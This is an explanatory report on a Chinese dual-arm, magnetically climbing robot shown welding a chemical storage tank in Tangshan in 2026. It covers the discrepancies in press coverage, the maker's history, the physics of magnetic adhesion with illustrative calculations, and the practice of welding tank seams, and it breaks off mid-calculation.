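# The wall-climbing humanoid robot that welds chemical storage tanks in China

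## What went to work in April 2026, and where

In April 2026, Chinese state television presented a wall-climbing robot that weighs about 90 kg, rolls over vertical steel on a wheeled magnetic base and works with two human-like arms. RobotPlusPlus, a company from Zhejiang province in eastern China, developed it to weld, inspect and remove rust on chemical storage tanks, ships' hulls and similar structures, where people otherwise work from scaffolds, ropes and lifting platforms. The robot is an example of embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. Industry has long used crawlers, which are wheeled or tracked machines that climb steel walls by magnetism, but a crawler usually does one task, while the new robot can change tools. Press coverage describes the robot without giving a product name, so this report calls it "the dual-arm robot".

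### The report from Tangshan

On 12 April 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV released a video of 1 minute 25 seconds, *China deploys embodied AI robots in high-risk environment operations* (2026), through its international service, CCTV+. The shot list places the scene in Tangshan, an industrial port city in Hebei province. The video shows the robot at work, workers operating it, and Pu Xiao, who heads the team that developed it. The dateline reads only "Recent", so the robot may have climbed the wall somewhat before the broadcast.

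CGTN, the English-language state channel, added that the place was a construction site for a large chemical storage tank. Neither channel named the site's owner. The credits of the full Chinese text, which the news site Huanqiu (环球网) carried as *我国特种机器人迈上具身智能新台阶*, list Tangshan's television station and the media centre of Caofeidian, the city's port district. This is weak evidence that the site was in Caofeidian, since a port district is a likely place for new chemical tanks. But the same broadcast also covered a robot that inspects undersea cables and another that levels grain in silos, and the local crews may have helped with those instead.

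The channels' reports also differ on how much work the robot was doing. In its longer item, CGTN wrote that the robot "demonstrated its ability" on vertical metal. CGTN's *China deploys embodied AI robots for high-risk tasks* (2026), a brief from the same evening, said it was "now being used" on tanks, ships and energy facilities. CCTV said in Chinese that the robot *can* replace people on such structures, so the brief seems to have presented possible uses as current ones. The construction-site account describes one robot on one tank.

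*依托海量场景数据，史河机器人打造具身智能特种机器人* (2026), a company profile from the end of June that NetEase (网易) republished from the business outlet Cyzone, reported that the company had finished engineering prototypes, was producing in small batches and was setting up demonstration projects with a few leading customers. "Went to work" therefore probably means a demonstration on a real site. None of the April coverage gives a length of seam welded, an area cleaned or a number of days on the wall.

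### The machine

The robot's lower half is a magnetic base, which according to CCTV holds on so firmly that the machine can carry a hanging adult and still move. Its upper half is a torso with two arms. Each arm ends in an exchangeable tool, called an end-effector, which can be a welding torch, a grinder, a spray head, or a probe for non-destructive testing (checking metal or welds for flaws without damaging them, for example by ultrasound or X-rays). CGTN described one hand grinding while the other welds.

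CCTV reported that the robot has 15 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, such as the turning of one joint. Twelve are in the arms, so each arm has six if the two are alike. An arm needs three to place a tool (left-right, up-down, in-out) and three more to point it (two for the direction it faces, one for its roll about that direction), so six suitably arranged joints are just enough to do both within the arm's reach. For a given position and angle of the torch, the elbow then has only a handful of possible postures, and if a bracket or pipe blocks all of them, the base has to move. A human arm has seven degrees of freedom from shoulder to wrist, which is why a person can hold a hand still on a table and swing the elbow.

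The other three degrees of freedom remain unexplained, but they could belong to the base, a waist or a head. Xinhua's *China's embodied AI robots take on high-risk industrial frontiers* (2026) attributed all 15 to the arms, but two matching arms would have an even total. CCTV's version, 15 for the whole body and 12 for the arms, is more specific and more plausible.

The robot draws power through a cable, so it can work through a shift without stopping to recharge. This matters because it has to hold itself on the wall, drive two arms and possibly run a grinder at the same time. But it also has to pull the cable's weight up the wall.

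The company intends a person and an AI model to share control of the robot. CCTV's reporter moved its arms by teleoperation, or remote control, wearing a virtual-reality headset while the robot copied the reporter's own arm movements. The company also trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, on records of earlier jobs. 网易 reported that in late June the machines still ran mainly by teleoperation.

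### "Humanoid", and "first"

The robot has no legs. Legs would be a handicap on a tank wall because each step would mean breaking the magnetic grip of one foot. "Humanoid" refers only to the half above the base. CCTV's Chinese text uses the word this way, describing humanoid arms and an upper body in the shape of a humanoid robot. The shape is useful because an operator can steer two arms placed like a person's by moving their own. It does not indicate how well the robot interprets its surroundings.

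The claim that the robot was a first changed in translation. CCTV called it the country's first "embodied-intelligence special-purpose robot" (具身智能特种机器人). "Special-purpose" is the usual Chinese category for robots that replace people in dangerous or extreme surroundings, such as firefighting or underwater work. CCTV's claim was that embodied AI had arrived in a class of machines that had mostly done fixed routines. CGTN's English item said China had put into operation its "first embodied intelligent humanoid robot" for high-risk industrial tasks, which could lead an English reader to conclude that no humanoid had done dangerous factory work in China before.

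Neither version makes it the first robot to climb a steel wall or work on a tank. RobotPlusPlus alone had been selling climbing machines for years. Even the Chinese claim depends on what counts as embodied AI. Arms that copy a person's movements one to one need fast motors and a good data link, but no AI model. If the April demonstration ran as CCTV's reporter described it, the AI model, the part that was new in kind, was not controlling the arms on camera. The "first" is best taken as CCTV's label for a type of product.

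### How a tank goes up

A large storage tank is a steel cylinder on a flat steel floor. Builders make its wall, called the shell, from rectangular plates rolled to the tank's curve and set edge to edge in horizontal rings called courses. Vertical seams join the plates within a course, and horizontal seams join one course to the next. Builders stagger the vertical seams between courses, like the joints in a brick wall, so that no single line of weld runs up the whole shell.

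The courses get thinner towards the top, because the liquid presses harder the deeper it is. For a thin cylinder the required thickness is roughly

*t* = *ρ g h r* / *σ*

where *ρ* is the density of the liquid, *g* the acceleration of gravity, *h* the depth below the surface, *r* the tank's radius and *σ* the stress that the steel may safely carry. Take an invented tank, 40 m across and 20 m high, full of water, in steel allowed 160 megapascals. The bottom of the wall needs about 25 mm of steel. Halfway up, 12 mm is enough. Near the top the formula gives almost nothing, and builders use a minimum thickness instead so that the wall does not buckle in the wind. A robot that climbs such a shell meets thick plate at the bottom and thin plate at the top, which affects both its magnets and its welding.

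The same invented tank, with eight courses 2.5 m high and plates about 10 m long, would have about 880 m of horizontal seam between courses, 260 m of vertical seam, and 2,500 square metres of outer wall to clean and paint. These figures illustrate the amount of work, but they do not describe the tank in Tangshan, whose size nobody has reported.

Builders can stack the courses in two ways. They can start at the bottom and lift each new course on top with a crane, so the welders climb as the tank grows. Or they can build the top course first, jack it up, and slide the next one in underneath, so most of the welding happens near the ground. Chinese contractors use both methods. The jacking method leaves much less welding at height for the dual-arm robot to take over. The April coverage does not show which method the Tangshan builders used.

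Crews build a new tank in a fairly fixed order. They first fit the plates and hold them in place with short tack welds. Welders usually finish the vertical seams in each ring of plates before the horizontal seam that joins it to the next, so the ring can shrink as it cools before the next ring restrains it. Inspectors then check the seams by eye and with X-rays or ultrasound, and welders grind out and redo whatever fails. Next, the builders fill the tank with water to check that it is strong enough and doesn't leak. They clean and paint the seams after this test, because paint can hide a crack or plug a small leak. By then the bare strips along the welds have scale and fresh rust, which a crew has to remove so the paint will stick.

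The order of work is different on an old tank. Xu Huayang, the founder of RobotPlusPlus, told Cyzone that the robot first grinds off loose rust, then checks the metal underneath. If the metal is sound, it paints. If not, it welds the flaw, grinds again and paints. Repair work explains the exchangeable tools better than new construction does. On a building site, days or weeks may pass between welding a seam and painting it, so specialised crews can come and go. In a repair, all four jobs happen on the same patch of wall within a short time, and a machine that can do only one of them has to come down before another can go up.

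### People on the wall

Workers reach a tank's shell using scaffolding, platforms hung from its top edge, lift baskets or ropes. Much of their work there is "hot work", meaning work that produces flames, sparks or great heat, such as welding and grinding. Xu told Xinhua that workers would hang in mid-air for hours in wind, sun and dust.

A more detailed account comes from the Wudongde hydropower station, where a different team was developing another climbing robot. 李 (2026), in *翻越困住行业三十年的“直角”*, a report for China Youth Daily, described how workers there maintain a crane more than 30 m above the floor. They climb a nearly vertical iron ladder that sways a little with each step, then build a scaffold pole by pole to reach the spot that needs grinding or paint. They have to move their safety locks every time they shift position, and experienced workers sometimes skipped this step, which led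 to accidents. A tank shell is a simpler shape than a crane, but the routine is much the same. A large share of the effort and exposure to danger comes from getting to the work and moving along it.

### Who made it

On 6 May, Xinhua named the producer as RobotPlusPlus, whose Chinese name is Shihe (史河). The Cyzone profile in June also identified Shihe as the maker of two new robots, one with a magnetic base and humanoid arms for ships and chemical tanks, and mentioned that CCTV had reported on them.

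On 28 July the robot appeared in Beijing at an exhibition of robot skills put on by the state broadcaster. *国内首个"飞檐走壁"具身智能特种机器人亮相央视* (钟, 2026), an article on the trade site IT168, credited it and a six-armed machine from the same show to Shanghai Sazhi, a maker of multi-armed factory robots. The machine in the article is plainly the one from Tangshan, with the same 90 kg weight, 100,000 hours of training data, and pairing of a grinding hand and a welding hand. But *一周内两次登上《新闻联播》，闵行这家企业靠的是啥？* (宿, 2026), in which Sazhi's home district in Shanghai celebrated the company's part in the exhibition, mentioned only its four-armed and six-armed robots. A district office praising a local firm would be unlikely to leave out a wall-climber that had been on national television. RobotPlusPlus made the robot, and IT168 most likely merged two exhibitors into one.

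ITBear's *浙江国资等产业资本集体下注 史河机器人C轮融资数亿元加速全球布局* (2026) dates RobotPlusPlus to 2015, when Xu, then a doctoral student in mechanical engineering at Tsinghua University, started a smart-hardware venture with fellow students, and puts the turn to robots in 2017. RobotPlusPlus counted its age from 2017 when it announced an earlier funding round. Xu's team visited more than a dozen crews that work at height before choosing a product, and ITBear reports that it later wrote off four or five product lines at a cost of over 100 million yuan.

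RobotPlusPlus's successful product line was a crawler that strips rust from ships. Ma (2026), in *Chinese robotics is quietly cornering a new niche* (South China Morning Post), still presented this hull-cleaning robot as the company's flagship. The company says it has more than 70% of the Chinese market for such machines and that they have treated over 10,000 large ships. These figures cover single-purpose crawlers and don't measure the dual-arm robot's performance. The crawlers' limits help explain why the dual-arm robot exists. Xu told Cyzone that stripping whole hulls, which the crawlers do well, makes up only about 30% of ship repair. The remaining 70% is scattered patches of rust that someone has to find and treat one at a time, which requires a machine with something like arms.

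### After April

CCTV returned to the robot on 17 July with a short clip, *联播一瞬丨垂直墙面飞檐走壁！具身智能特种机器人登场* (古, 2026), which again featured welding, grinding and virtual-reality control. The credited reporter is the one who went to Tangshan, so the footage may well date from the spring. The Beijing exhibition followed eleven days later. IT168 called it a formal debut, although the robot had supposedly started work three and a half months earlier.

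The company raised new money in the same month. 钛媒体's news flash *史河机器人获数亿元C轮融资* put the round at several hundred million yuan. In an English-language release of 15 September, RobotPlusPlus (2026) said that it would spend the money on expansion abroad and on embodied AI. ITBear listed trade fairs the company planned to attend in the second half of the year, including the World Robot Conference and the maritime fair in Hamburg. It also reported that, three months after the dual-arm robot appeared on television, several orders for embodied-AI systems in shipping, wind power and chemicals were under negotiation.

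The September release is the latest known company news as of early December 2026. Reports describe the number of dual-arm robots built only as a "small batch", and none follows up on the tank in Tangshan. An investor quoted by ITBear spoke of a "Bumblebee" (大黄蜂) robot already placed with a state-owned group in Guangxi, in southern China. This may be the dual-arm robot's product name, but the investor did not describe the machine, and it could just as easily be one of the company's crawlers.

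## How the robot holds on to a vertical steel wall

A magnet pulls the robot straight towards the wall, and gravity pulls it down along the wall. The magnet supports the robot's weight only indirectly, by pressing the wheels against the plate so that friction between the tyres and the steel keeps the robot from sliding. A stronger magnet, grippier tyres or a cleaner wall all improve the robot's hold.

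Across a narrow gap, a magnet pulls on steel with a force of roughly

*F* = *B*² *S* / (2*μ*₀)

where *B* is the strength of the magnetic field in the gap, *S* the area of the magnet's poles and *μ*₀ a physical constant. At half a tesla, which strong permanent magnets can reach close to steel, every square centimetre pulls with about 10 newtons (N), the weight of one kilogram. Magnets covering a square 18 cm on a side would pull with about 3,200 N. Because the formula squares the field, half the field gives only a quarter of the pull, so a few millimetres between magnet and steel matter a great deal.

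### Sliding and peeling

The robot slides down the wall if

*μF* < *W*

where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyres and wall, *F* the total magnetic pull and *W* the robot's weight.

It can also peel off from the top. Its centre of mass stands some distance out from the wall, so its weight tends to rotate it outwards about the lower wheels, like a shelf whose top screws have come loose. If the magnets pull equally at the upper and lower wheels, the upper wheels lift when

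*F* · *L*/2 < *W* · *h*

where *L* is the distance between upper and lower wheels and *h* the distance of the centre of mass from the wall. *Development of a Steel Bridge Climbing Robot* (2018) analyses the same two failures for a small tank-like inspection robot.

The April coverage gave the robot's weight but not its dimensions or the strength of its magnets. An illustrative calculation can use the reported 90 kg (883 N) and assumed values of *h* = 0.35 m, *L* = 0.6 m and *μ* = 0.5. The magnets then need 883 / 0.5 = 1,770 N to prevent sliding and 2 × 883 × 0.35 / 0.6 = 1,030 N to prevent peeling. Preventing sliding takes more force, so it sets the requirement.

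The table extends the example. The person weighs 75 kg and hangs 0.5 m from the wall. A dusty or wet surface lowers *μ* to 0.3. The rows with arms out and a grinder depend on assumptions explained below.

| Illustrative case | Pull to prevent sliding, *μ* = 0.5 | Pull to prevent sliding, *μ* = 0.3 | Pull to prevent peeling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat crawler of 90 kg, *h* = 0.1 m | 1,770 N | 2,940 N | 290 N |
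| Robot alone | 1,770 N | 2,940 N | 1,030 N |
| Robot with arms out | 1,770 N | 2,940 N | 1,260 N |
| Robot with arms out, grinding | 1,870 N | 3,040 N | 1,590 N |
| Robot with hanging person | 3,240 N | 5,400 N | 2,260 N |

The person nearly doubles the magnetic pull the robot needs, and the dirty surface then raises it by another two thirds. Every extra kilogram requires about 20 N more pull at *μ* = 0.5 and 33 N more at *μ* = 0.3. The power cable's weight also counts. If 15 kg of cable hangs from the robot, the magnets must supply roughly 290 N more, even on a clean wall.

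The assumed friction is realistic. In *High-Load-Density Electro-Permanent Magnetic Foot*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured up to 660 N of friction from a rubber-soled magnetic foot that pulled with up to 1,200 N, a ratio of 0.55. In *Design and Analysis on an Adaptive Wall-climbing Robot Structure*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2024) assumed a ratio of 0.8 for wheels that grip and 0.5 for wheels that slip. If a real tyre loses friction like this when it slips, a robot with little margin will keep sliding once it starts.

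Turning also reduces grip. When Hu and colleagues' robot switches between vertical and sideways travel, two of its four driving wheels skid while the other two hold. The team therefore sized each wheel's magnets for half the load instead of a quarter, and added a safety factor of 1.5. The same factor would raise the requirement for the hanging person on a dirty wall from 5,400 N to 8,100 N.

A wall that leans over the robot is harder to hold on to than a vertical one, because gravity also pulls the wheels away from the steel. For a wall that leans outwards by an angle *β*, Hu and colleagues derived the condition *F* ≥ *W* cos *β* / *μ* + *W* sin *β*. With the example's figures, the robot needs the most holding force, 1,970 N, at about 27° past vertical. The shell of an ordinary storage tank never leans that far, but the lower half of a spherical gas tank does.

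A whole robot can carry less than the sum of its magnets' ratings. Li and colleagues fitted four of their magnetic feet to an 18 kg robot dog. It held an extra 20 kg while hanging from a steel ceiling, but the team demonstrated only 8 kg on a vertical wall. The robot and the 8 kg load together weigh about 255 N, while the four feet could supply up to 2,640 N of friction. The team did not test the robot to failure, and the leg joints may have been the weak point.

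### What the arms add

A flat crawler keeps its centre of mass close to the wall, so peeling hardly affects its design. A humanoid upper body puts mass farther from the wall, and reaching outwards moves the arms farther still. The figures in the table are for arms and tools with an assumed combined weight of 20 kg, moving from an assumed 0.35 m to 0.7 m off the wall. This movement adds 230 N to the pull needed to prevent peeling, but leaves the sliding condition unchanged because the robot gets no heavier.

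Grinding requires more force from the magnets, because the steel pushes back when the grinder presses on it. *Empowering humans with robots*, a brochure from RobotPlusPlus under its brand name ROBOT++, lists a force of up to 100 N for a machine that cleans steel with rotating bristles. If the dual-arm robot presses equally hard at a point 1 m above its lower wheels, the magnets need 100 N more to replace the lost contact force and 330 N more to keep the robot from peeling off the wall. The push has more leverage when the arm reaches higher.

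An arm stretched sideways also twists the base in the plane of the wall. Suppose 10 kg of arm and tool reaches 0.6 m to one side with nothing to balance it, and the left and right wheels are 0.5 m apart. The most heavily loaded wheel then needs about a tenth more friction.

On these assumptions, the upper body adds little to the magnetic pull the robot needs, because sliding remains the stricter condition in every row. Better tyres would change that, because peeling becomes the stricter condition once *h* exceeds *L*/(2*μ*), which is 0.6 m at *μ* = 0.5 but only 0.375 m at *μ* = 0.8. With the better tyres, a flat crawler grinding with 100 N needs a pull of about 1,200 N, while the dual-arm robot with its arms out still needs 1,590 N, a third more. A heavy upper body therefore limits how much the designers can reduce the magnets by using better tyres. They could lengthen the base, but a longer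 base is harder to fit to a curved wall.

### Which machine carried what

The dual-arm robot is the one that held a hanging adult, but CCTV gave neither the person's weight nor their distance from the wall. If the illustrative figures are roughly right, the magnets pull with at least 3,200 N on clean steel. Hanging an adult from the robot is a useful load test because a person weighs far more than a welding torch or grinder, but it doesn't test the grip on rust or at a weld bead.

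The reported 150 kg payload probably belongs to a different machine. *半年销售额破亿，订单排到11月！探秘九江“钢铁蜘蛛侠”智造工厂* (Jiangxi Daily, 2026) describes a machine of about 90 kg that a reporter saw on 17 July at the company's factory in Jiujiang, on a vertical test wall more than ten metres high. Deng Jingyu, a manager there, said it could move freely with 150 kg of additional tools. The machine's weight matches that of the dual-arm robot, but the article does not mention arms. Both the weight and the load match the HighMate V40, a hull-cleaning crawler that ROBOT++ lists at 91 kg with a safe working load of 150 kg.

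The brochure gives another reason for doubt. Its strongest bare platform, the P40, also carries 150 kg but weighs 80 kg. If the dual-arm robot stood on a P40, only 10 kg of its weight would be left for the torso and two six-joint arms, which is hardly enough. The next platform down, the P30, weighs 65 kg and carries 80 kg. A 25 kg upper body would leave 55 kg of that capacity, less than most adults weigh. Either the company built a new base for the robot, or the adult hanging from the robot used up some of the safety margin.

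Reports on the company's robots also mention a load-to-weight ratio of 3:1, which would mean 270 kg for a 90 kg machine. The highest ratio in the brochure is the P40's, at just under 2:1. Hu and colleagues cite a similar ratio, 2.02, for a tracked climber that another team designed for heavy loads. The reports don't describe a load test, so 3:1 is a poor guide to what the dual-arm robot can carry.

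### If the power cable fails

CCTV attributed the robot's hold to its powerful "electromagnetic" properties (电磁性能). Taken literally, this means current flowing through coils keeps it on the wall. An ordinary electromagnet stops holding when the current stops, so a robot that depended on one and drew its power through a cable would fall if the cable failed, unless it also carried a battery.

A permanent magnet needs no current, so it keeps pulling during a power cut. Li and colleagues point out that electromagnets are also bulky, use a lot of power and heat up under continuous current. The maker's brochure describes one of its earlier machines, a crawler for cleaning tanks in explosive atmospheres, as a permanent-magnet robot. The dual-arm robot most likely uses permanent magnets too, and CCTV probably used the word loosely, but a buyer would still want this confirmed in writing.

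An intermediate type, the electro-permanent magnet, could also fairly be called "electromagnetic". The foot that Li and colleagues built contains strong neodymium magnets and others made of an aluminium-nickel-cobalt alloy, which a pulse of current through a coil can reverse. When both kinds point the same way, their field passes into the wall and the foot holds. When they oppose each other, most of the field stays inside the foot and the foot lets go. Switching on at full strength took 35 milliseconds and about 15 joules, and the foot then held without current.

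During a power cut, a wheeled robot can roll down the wall even while its magnets hold it against the steel. Hu and colleagues chose motors with a 25:1 gear reduction partly to prevent this, because high gearing makes it hard for the robot's weight to turn the motors backwards. Brakes would do the same. Xinhua described the robot on the tank wall as free of safety harnesses. If it had no safety line, only its magnets and wheels held it up.

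The reliability of permanent magnets has a price. They cannot simply be off, so a strong one makes the robot harder to drive and harder to take down. Designers get around this by moving the magnet:

- *Lever.* *Optimization Design and Flexible Detection Method of a Surface Adaptation Wall-Climbing Robot* describes a petrochemical-tank crawler with a lever mechanism that frees its magnetic wheels from the wall.
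- *Rotation.* Engineers at Jiaxing University and a partner university hung a magnet from the wheel axle so that a motor could swing it away from the wall. In *Derivation and Experimental Validation of Multi-Parameter Performance Optimization of Magnetic Adhesion Unit* (2025), they report that the pull fell to half at 25° and to about 10 N beyond 60°.
- *Adjustable gap.* Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Magnetic Adhesion Force Estimation Method for Wall-Climbing Robots*, used hydraulic actuators to bring the magnets close to the wall while the robot stands and works, and to draw them back while it drives.

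An adjustable gap would suit a machine that has to hold still while it grinds or guides a torch and then move on. *Adaptive Skid-Steering Control Approach for Robots on Uncertain Inclined Planes* describes a similar climber, made by a Shanghai company for manipulation work. The climber combines permanent magnets with a hydraulic actuator, a force sensor and polyurethane-coated wheels, and can carry 70 kg.

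### Paint, rust and thin plate

Everything between magnet and steel widens the gap. The Jiaxing team measured this by moving a steel plate away from its magnet very slowly, at 0.1 mm per second. At the normal gap of 5 mm, the magnet pulled with 3,010 N, about 9% more than the simulation had predicted. The measurements fit the curve

*F* = 2782 *e*^(−0.095*d*) + 4622 *e*^(−0.257*d*)

where *d* is the gap in millimetres and *F* the pull in newtons. By this formula, 0.4 mm of paint costs about 6% of the pull and 1 mm of rust about 15%. An extra 5 mm costs more than half.

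Paint alone is manageable. Li and colleagues' robot climbed an 8 mm steel plate coated with 0.4 mm of paint at 0.12 metres per second. Rust is worse because it also affects friction. Loose scale can break away under a tyre and make the robot slide, even while its magnets are pulling hard. Grinding eventually solves the problem, but first makes things worse by covering the work area in dust, and steel dust clings to magnets.

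These measurements also show that magnets could hold the example's heavier loads. Two Jiaxing magnets would supply about 6,000 N at the normal gap, more than the 5,400 N needed for a hanging person on a dirty wall, and the team's robot has five of them. Zhao (2025), in *Design of permanent magnet adsorption*, required 800 N per magnet for a crawler that strips rust from hulls with water jets.

Thin plate also weakens the grip, because steel can carry only so much magnetic field. Once a plate is saturated, the rest of the field leaks out behind it and adds little pull. The thickness needed depends on the magnet. In simulations by Hu and colleagues, small magnets with pulls of about 75 N and 119 N lost almost no pull even on very thin plate. The 1,200 N foot of Li and colleagues needed about 6 mm of steel to approach full strength. Cao and colleagues studied a large array, with a modelled pull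 of about 6,300 N at a gap of 2 mm, and found that saturation stopped mattering at a plate thickness of around 10 mm.

Robots that grip strongly enough to carry a person also lose the most grip on thin steel. A storage tank's plates are thinnest at the top, where a fall would be longest, so a load test on thick plate near the ground would overstate the robot's grip at the top.

### Curves and weld beads

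A flat base does not fit a round tank exactly. If the left and right wheels are a distance *w* apart on a wall of radius *R*, the curve changes the gap under the middle of the base by about *w*²/(8*R*). For *w* = 0.5 m on the invented tank from the previous section, which is 40 m across, the change is 1.6 mm. On the inside of the tank the gap widens, and a Jiaxing magnet there would lose about 22% of its pull. If the tank's radius were 7.5 m, the magnet would lose nearly half. On the outside the gap narrows, which increases the pull, but the magnet may scrape the wall.

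ROBOT++ lists a minimum radius of 7.5 m for its V40 crawler, which therefore suits tanks at least 15 m across. The V45, whose base has a flexible hinge, can work on tanks with a radius as small as 4 m. Smaller research robots can handle much tighter curves. Hu and colleagues' robot, which weighs about 5 kg and has wheels that tilt independently, has a theoretical minimum radius of 0.46 m when it moves sideways. CCTV gave no minimum radius for the dual-arm robot, but it should have little difficulty on large storage tanks if its base resembles the earlier ones.

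Weld beads are a more frequent problem, because a robot travelling up a shell has to cross a horizontal seam at every course. As the upper wheels climb the bead, their magnets lift away from the plate. *Magnetic Wall-Climbing Robot with Adaptive Tracked Mobility and Anti-Overturning Modules* (Zhuang, Di and colleagues, 2026) attributes overturning at obstacles mainly to this local loss of grip and to the shift in the robot's centre of gravity. The robot in that paper has a spring linkage that uses the lift at its front end to press its rear end against the wall. The robot crossed obstacles up to 23 mm high on a vertical wall.

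Crossing a weld bead is riskier with the arms out. In the worked example, the magnets pull with a total of 2,400 N, half at the upper wheels and half at the lower, which is enough for the robot to grind with its arms out on a flat, clean wall. If a bead adds 3 mm to the gap at the upper wheels, they lose 37% of their pull by the Jiaxing curve, and the magnets' turning moment drops from 720 to about 450 newton-metres. The robot's weight with the arms out produces an opposing moment of about 380 newton-metres, so the robot stays on. If it is also grinding, the opposing moment reaches about 480 and the upper wheels lift. The loss of pull is probably smaller in practice because the bead is steel, but an operator would be wise to stop grinding and fold the arms before driving over a seam.

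Ordinary weld beads are only a few millimetres high, well within the 18 mm that the V40 can cross. The company's smaller grinding crawler, the B50, can cross less than 5 mm. Brackets, pipe connections and ladder supports stand much higher, and a wheeled base has to go around them. *Magnecko* (2025), which describes a four-legged climber, notes that wheeled climbers are often limited to continuous, unobstructed surfaces.

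### Warning signs before a fall

*Improved ICNN-LSTM Model Classification Based on Attitude Sensor Data* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a tracked climber can gradually peel off a wall under a heavy load. The load bends the front of the track away from the wall, which moves the magnets there further from the steel and weakens their pull. Fewer magnets then share the load, so the next ones lift more easily, until the whole machine detaches.

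Ma and colleagues used vibration to detect detached magnets early. Each attached magnet acts like a stiff spring between the robot and the wall. The robot shakes more slowly when fewer magnets are attached, and its natural frequency falls by about 30% if half of them let go. The team mounted a cheap motion sensor on a 50 cm carbon-fibre rod, which amplified the shaking, and trained a neural network to detect how many magnets were still attached. This would be harder on a dual-arm robot, because its grinder and moving arms also make it shake.

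Measuring the grip directly avoids that difficulty. Li and colleagues put a pressure sensor in each foot, and their controller reports a failure if the force drops below 800 N. Cao and colleagues instead calculate the pull from the measured gap. The calculation takes about 0.06 seconds, so a robot could check its grip many times a second as it drives. They have so far tested the method only offline and only for flat, thick steel, not for weld beads or the thin plates near the top of a tank.

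## Welding the seams of a tank

The robot's welds have to be as strong as the plates they join and stay leak-tight for decades. CGTN described the dual-arm robot as welding on a vertical wall, but did not report the welding process, speed or any test results. The demands of tank welding are much better documented.

In arc welding, an electric current jumps a gap of a few millimetres between a wire or rod and the steel. The arc melts the edges of both plates and, in most processes, the wire as well. The molten metal forms a small pool that moves along the seam with the arc and solidifies behind it.

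### From bare edge to cap

An arc melts only a few millimetres into solid steel, so fabricators bevel the edges of thicker plates to form a V-shaped groove where two plates meet edge to edge. *Welded Tanks for Oil Storage* (2016), an edition of the American Petroleum Institute's storage tank standard, API 650, allows shearing for these joints only on plates up to 10 mm thick, unless the buyer agrees to thicker ones. Gas-cut edges must be smooth and free of scale and slag, but a fine film of rust may remain after wire brushing.

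Fitters then line the plates up and tack them in place. In vertical seams, plates up to 16 mm thick may be out of line by at most 1.5 mm. In horizontal seams, the upper plate may stick out past the lower one by up to 20% of its thickness, which is 2.4 mm for a 12 mm plate. Anyone welding a vertical seam by hand has to remove the tacks along the way. With submerged-arc welding, a mechanised process, sound and clean tacks may be left in place to melt into the finished weld.

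The first pass, or root pass, joins the plates at the bottom of the groove, where the edges are thin and perhaps 2 mm apart. Too little heat leaves the edges unmelted, and too much burns a hole. A human welder watches the molten pool and changes speed as the gap varies. A machine needs either sensors to do the same or plates that fit very accurately.

Filling passes then build up the weld in the groove, layer by layer. Many processes leave slag, a glassy crust that protects the hot metal, and API requires welders to clean it off before the next layer. The last layer, the cap, stands slightly above the plate. For plates up to 13 mm thick, API's *Welded Tanks for Oil Storage* (2007), an earlier edition with addenda up to 2011, limits the cap's height above the plate to 2.5 mm in vertical seams and 3 mm in horizontal ones.

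Many shell seams then need the whole sequence again from the other side. The crew first grinds, chips or melts out the back of the root down to clean metal. A robot on the outside of the tank can weld only the outer side of such a seam, so someone has to move it inside or put a second robot there.

Weather can stop the work at any stage. API forbids welding on surfaces that are wet from rain, snow or ice, and in high wind unless the welder and the work are sheltered. If ordinary tank steel up to 32 mm thick is below freezing, the crew must warm it to at least 0 °C around the starting point and for 75 mm ahead of the arc. Many stronger steels must be at least 10 °C. To weld through a northern Chinese winter, a robot would need to carry a heater or have a person heat the steel ahead of it.

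### Molten steel on an upright wall

On a flat floor, gravity holds the pool in the groove. On a wall, gravity pulls it out, and surface tension has to hold it. The size at which the two forces balance is roughly

*ℓ* = √(*γ* / (*ρ g*))

where *γ* is the surface tension of the molten steel, *ρ* its density and *g* the acceleration of gravity. With 1.5 newtons per metre and 7,000 kg per cubic metre, *ℓ* is a little under 5 mm. Metal that has already frozen, the sides of the groove and the push of the arc all help, so real pools can be larger. But a welder on a wall still has to keep the pool small, and therefore lays more and thinner passes than on a floor.

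Vertical and horizontal seams pose different problems. Most welders take a vertical seam from the bottom up, so that the solidified metal supports the molten pool above it. This is slow and puts a lot of heat into the plate. Working downwards is faster, but the pool tends to run ahead of the arc and cover steel that hasn't melted yet.

In a horizontal seam, the molten metal slumps towards the lower plate, leaving a notch along the upper edge and a lip, called overlap, along the lower one. The lip may rest on the steel without joining it. Fabricators therefore often bevel the upper plate more steeply and keep the lower edge nearly flat as a ledge. *Study on the simultaneous control of the seam tracking and leg length*, from the South Korean university KAIST, describes the same slumping where an upright plate meets a flat one. It links overlap to weaker joints and concludes that a welding robot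 has to position its torch precisely.

Tank builders choose among several arc welding processes. In stick welding, the welder holds a rod whose coating produces gas and slag as it burns. Stick welding needs little equipment and tolerates some wind, but the welder has to stop every minute or two to change rods. Wire processes feed a thin wire continuously through the torch and shield the molten metal with gas, sometimes with flux inside the wire. They suit robots best because the wire does not run out every few centimetres, but a light breeze can blow the gas away.

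Submerged-arc welding buries the arc under loose powder. On a horizontal shell seam, a moving belt presses the powder against the wall. Electrogas welding fills a vertical seam in a single pass, while water-cooled copper shoes slide up the joint to hold in the molten metal. API permits these processes, but electrogas only if the builder and buyer agree to it. A robot arm could hold a wire torch fairly easily, but powder belts and copper shoes are better suited to a dedicated machine.

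### Heat input

Engineers describe how much heat a weld receives by the energy per millimetre of seam:

*Q* = *η* · *V* · *I* · 60 / (1000 · *v*)

Here *Q* is the heat input in kilojoules per millimetre, *η* the efficiency (the share of the arc's heat that reaches the steel), *V* the voltage, *I* the current in amperes and *v* the travel speed in millimetres per minute. A wire process at 20 V and 200 A, with an efficiency of 0.8 and a speed of 300 mm/min, has a heat input of 0.8 × 20 × 200 × 60 / (1000 × 300) = 0.64 kJ/mm. American practice usually leaves out the efficiency, which gives 0.80 kJ/mm for the same weld, so figures from different countries can't always be compared directly.

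If there is too little heat, the edges don't melt fully, and the steel beside the weld cools so fast that it can become hard and brittle. Too much heat makes the pool sag, warps the plates and coarsens the steel's grains, making it less tough. If the torch in the example slows to 100 mm/min, as it might while weaving up a vertical seam, the heat input triples to 1.92 kJ/mm. A brief pause in the arm's movement therefore changes the metal as well as the bead's appearance.

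### How much welding a tank takes

Another hypothetical tank is 30 m across and 16 m high, with eight courses of plates, each 2 m high. Its circumference is about 94 m, so the seven horizontal seams between the courses add up to 660 m. If each course has ten plates, the vertical seams add another 160 m. The total is 820 m, excluding the joint between shell and floor. At 300 mm/min, one pass along these seams takes about 46 hours of arc time.

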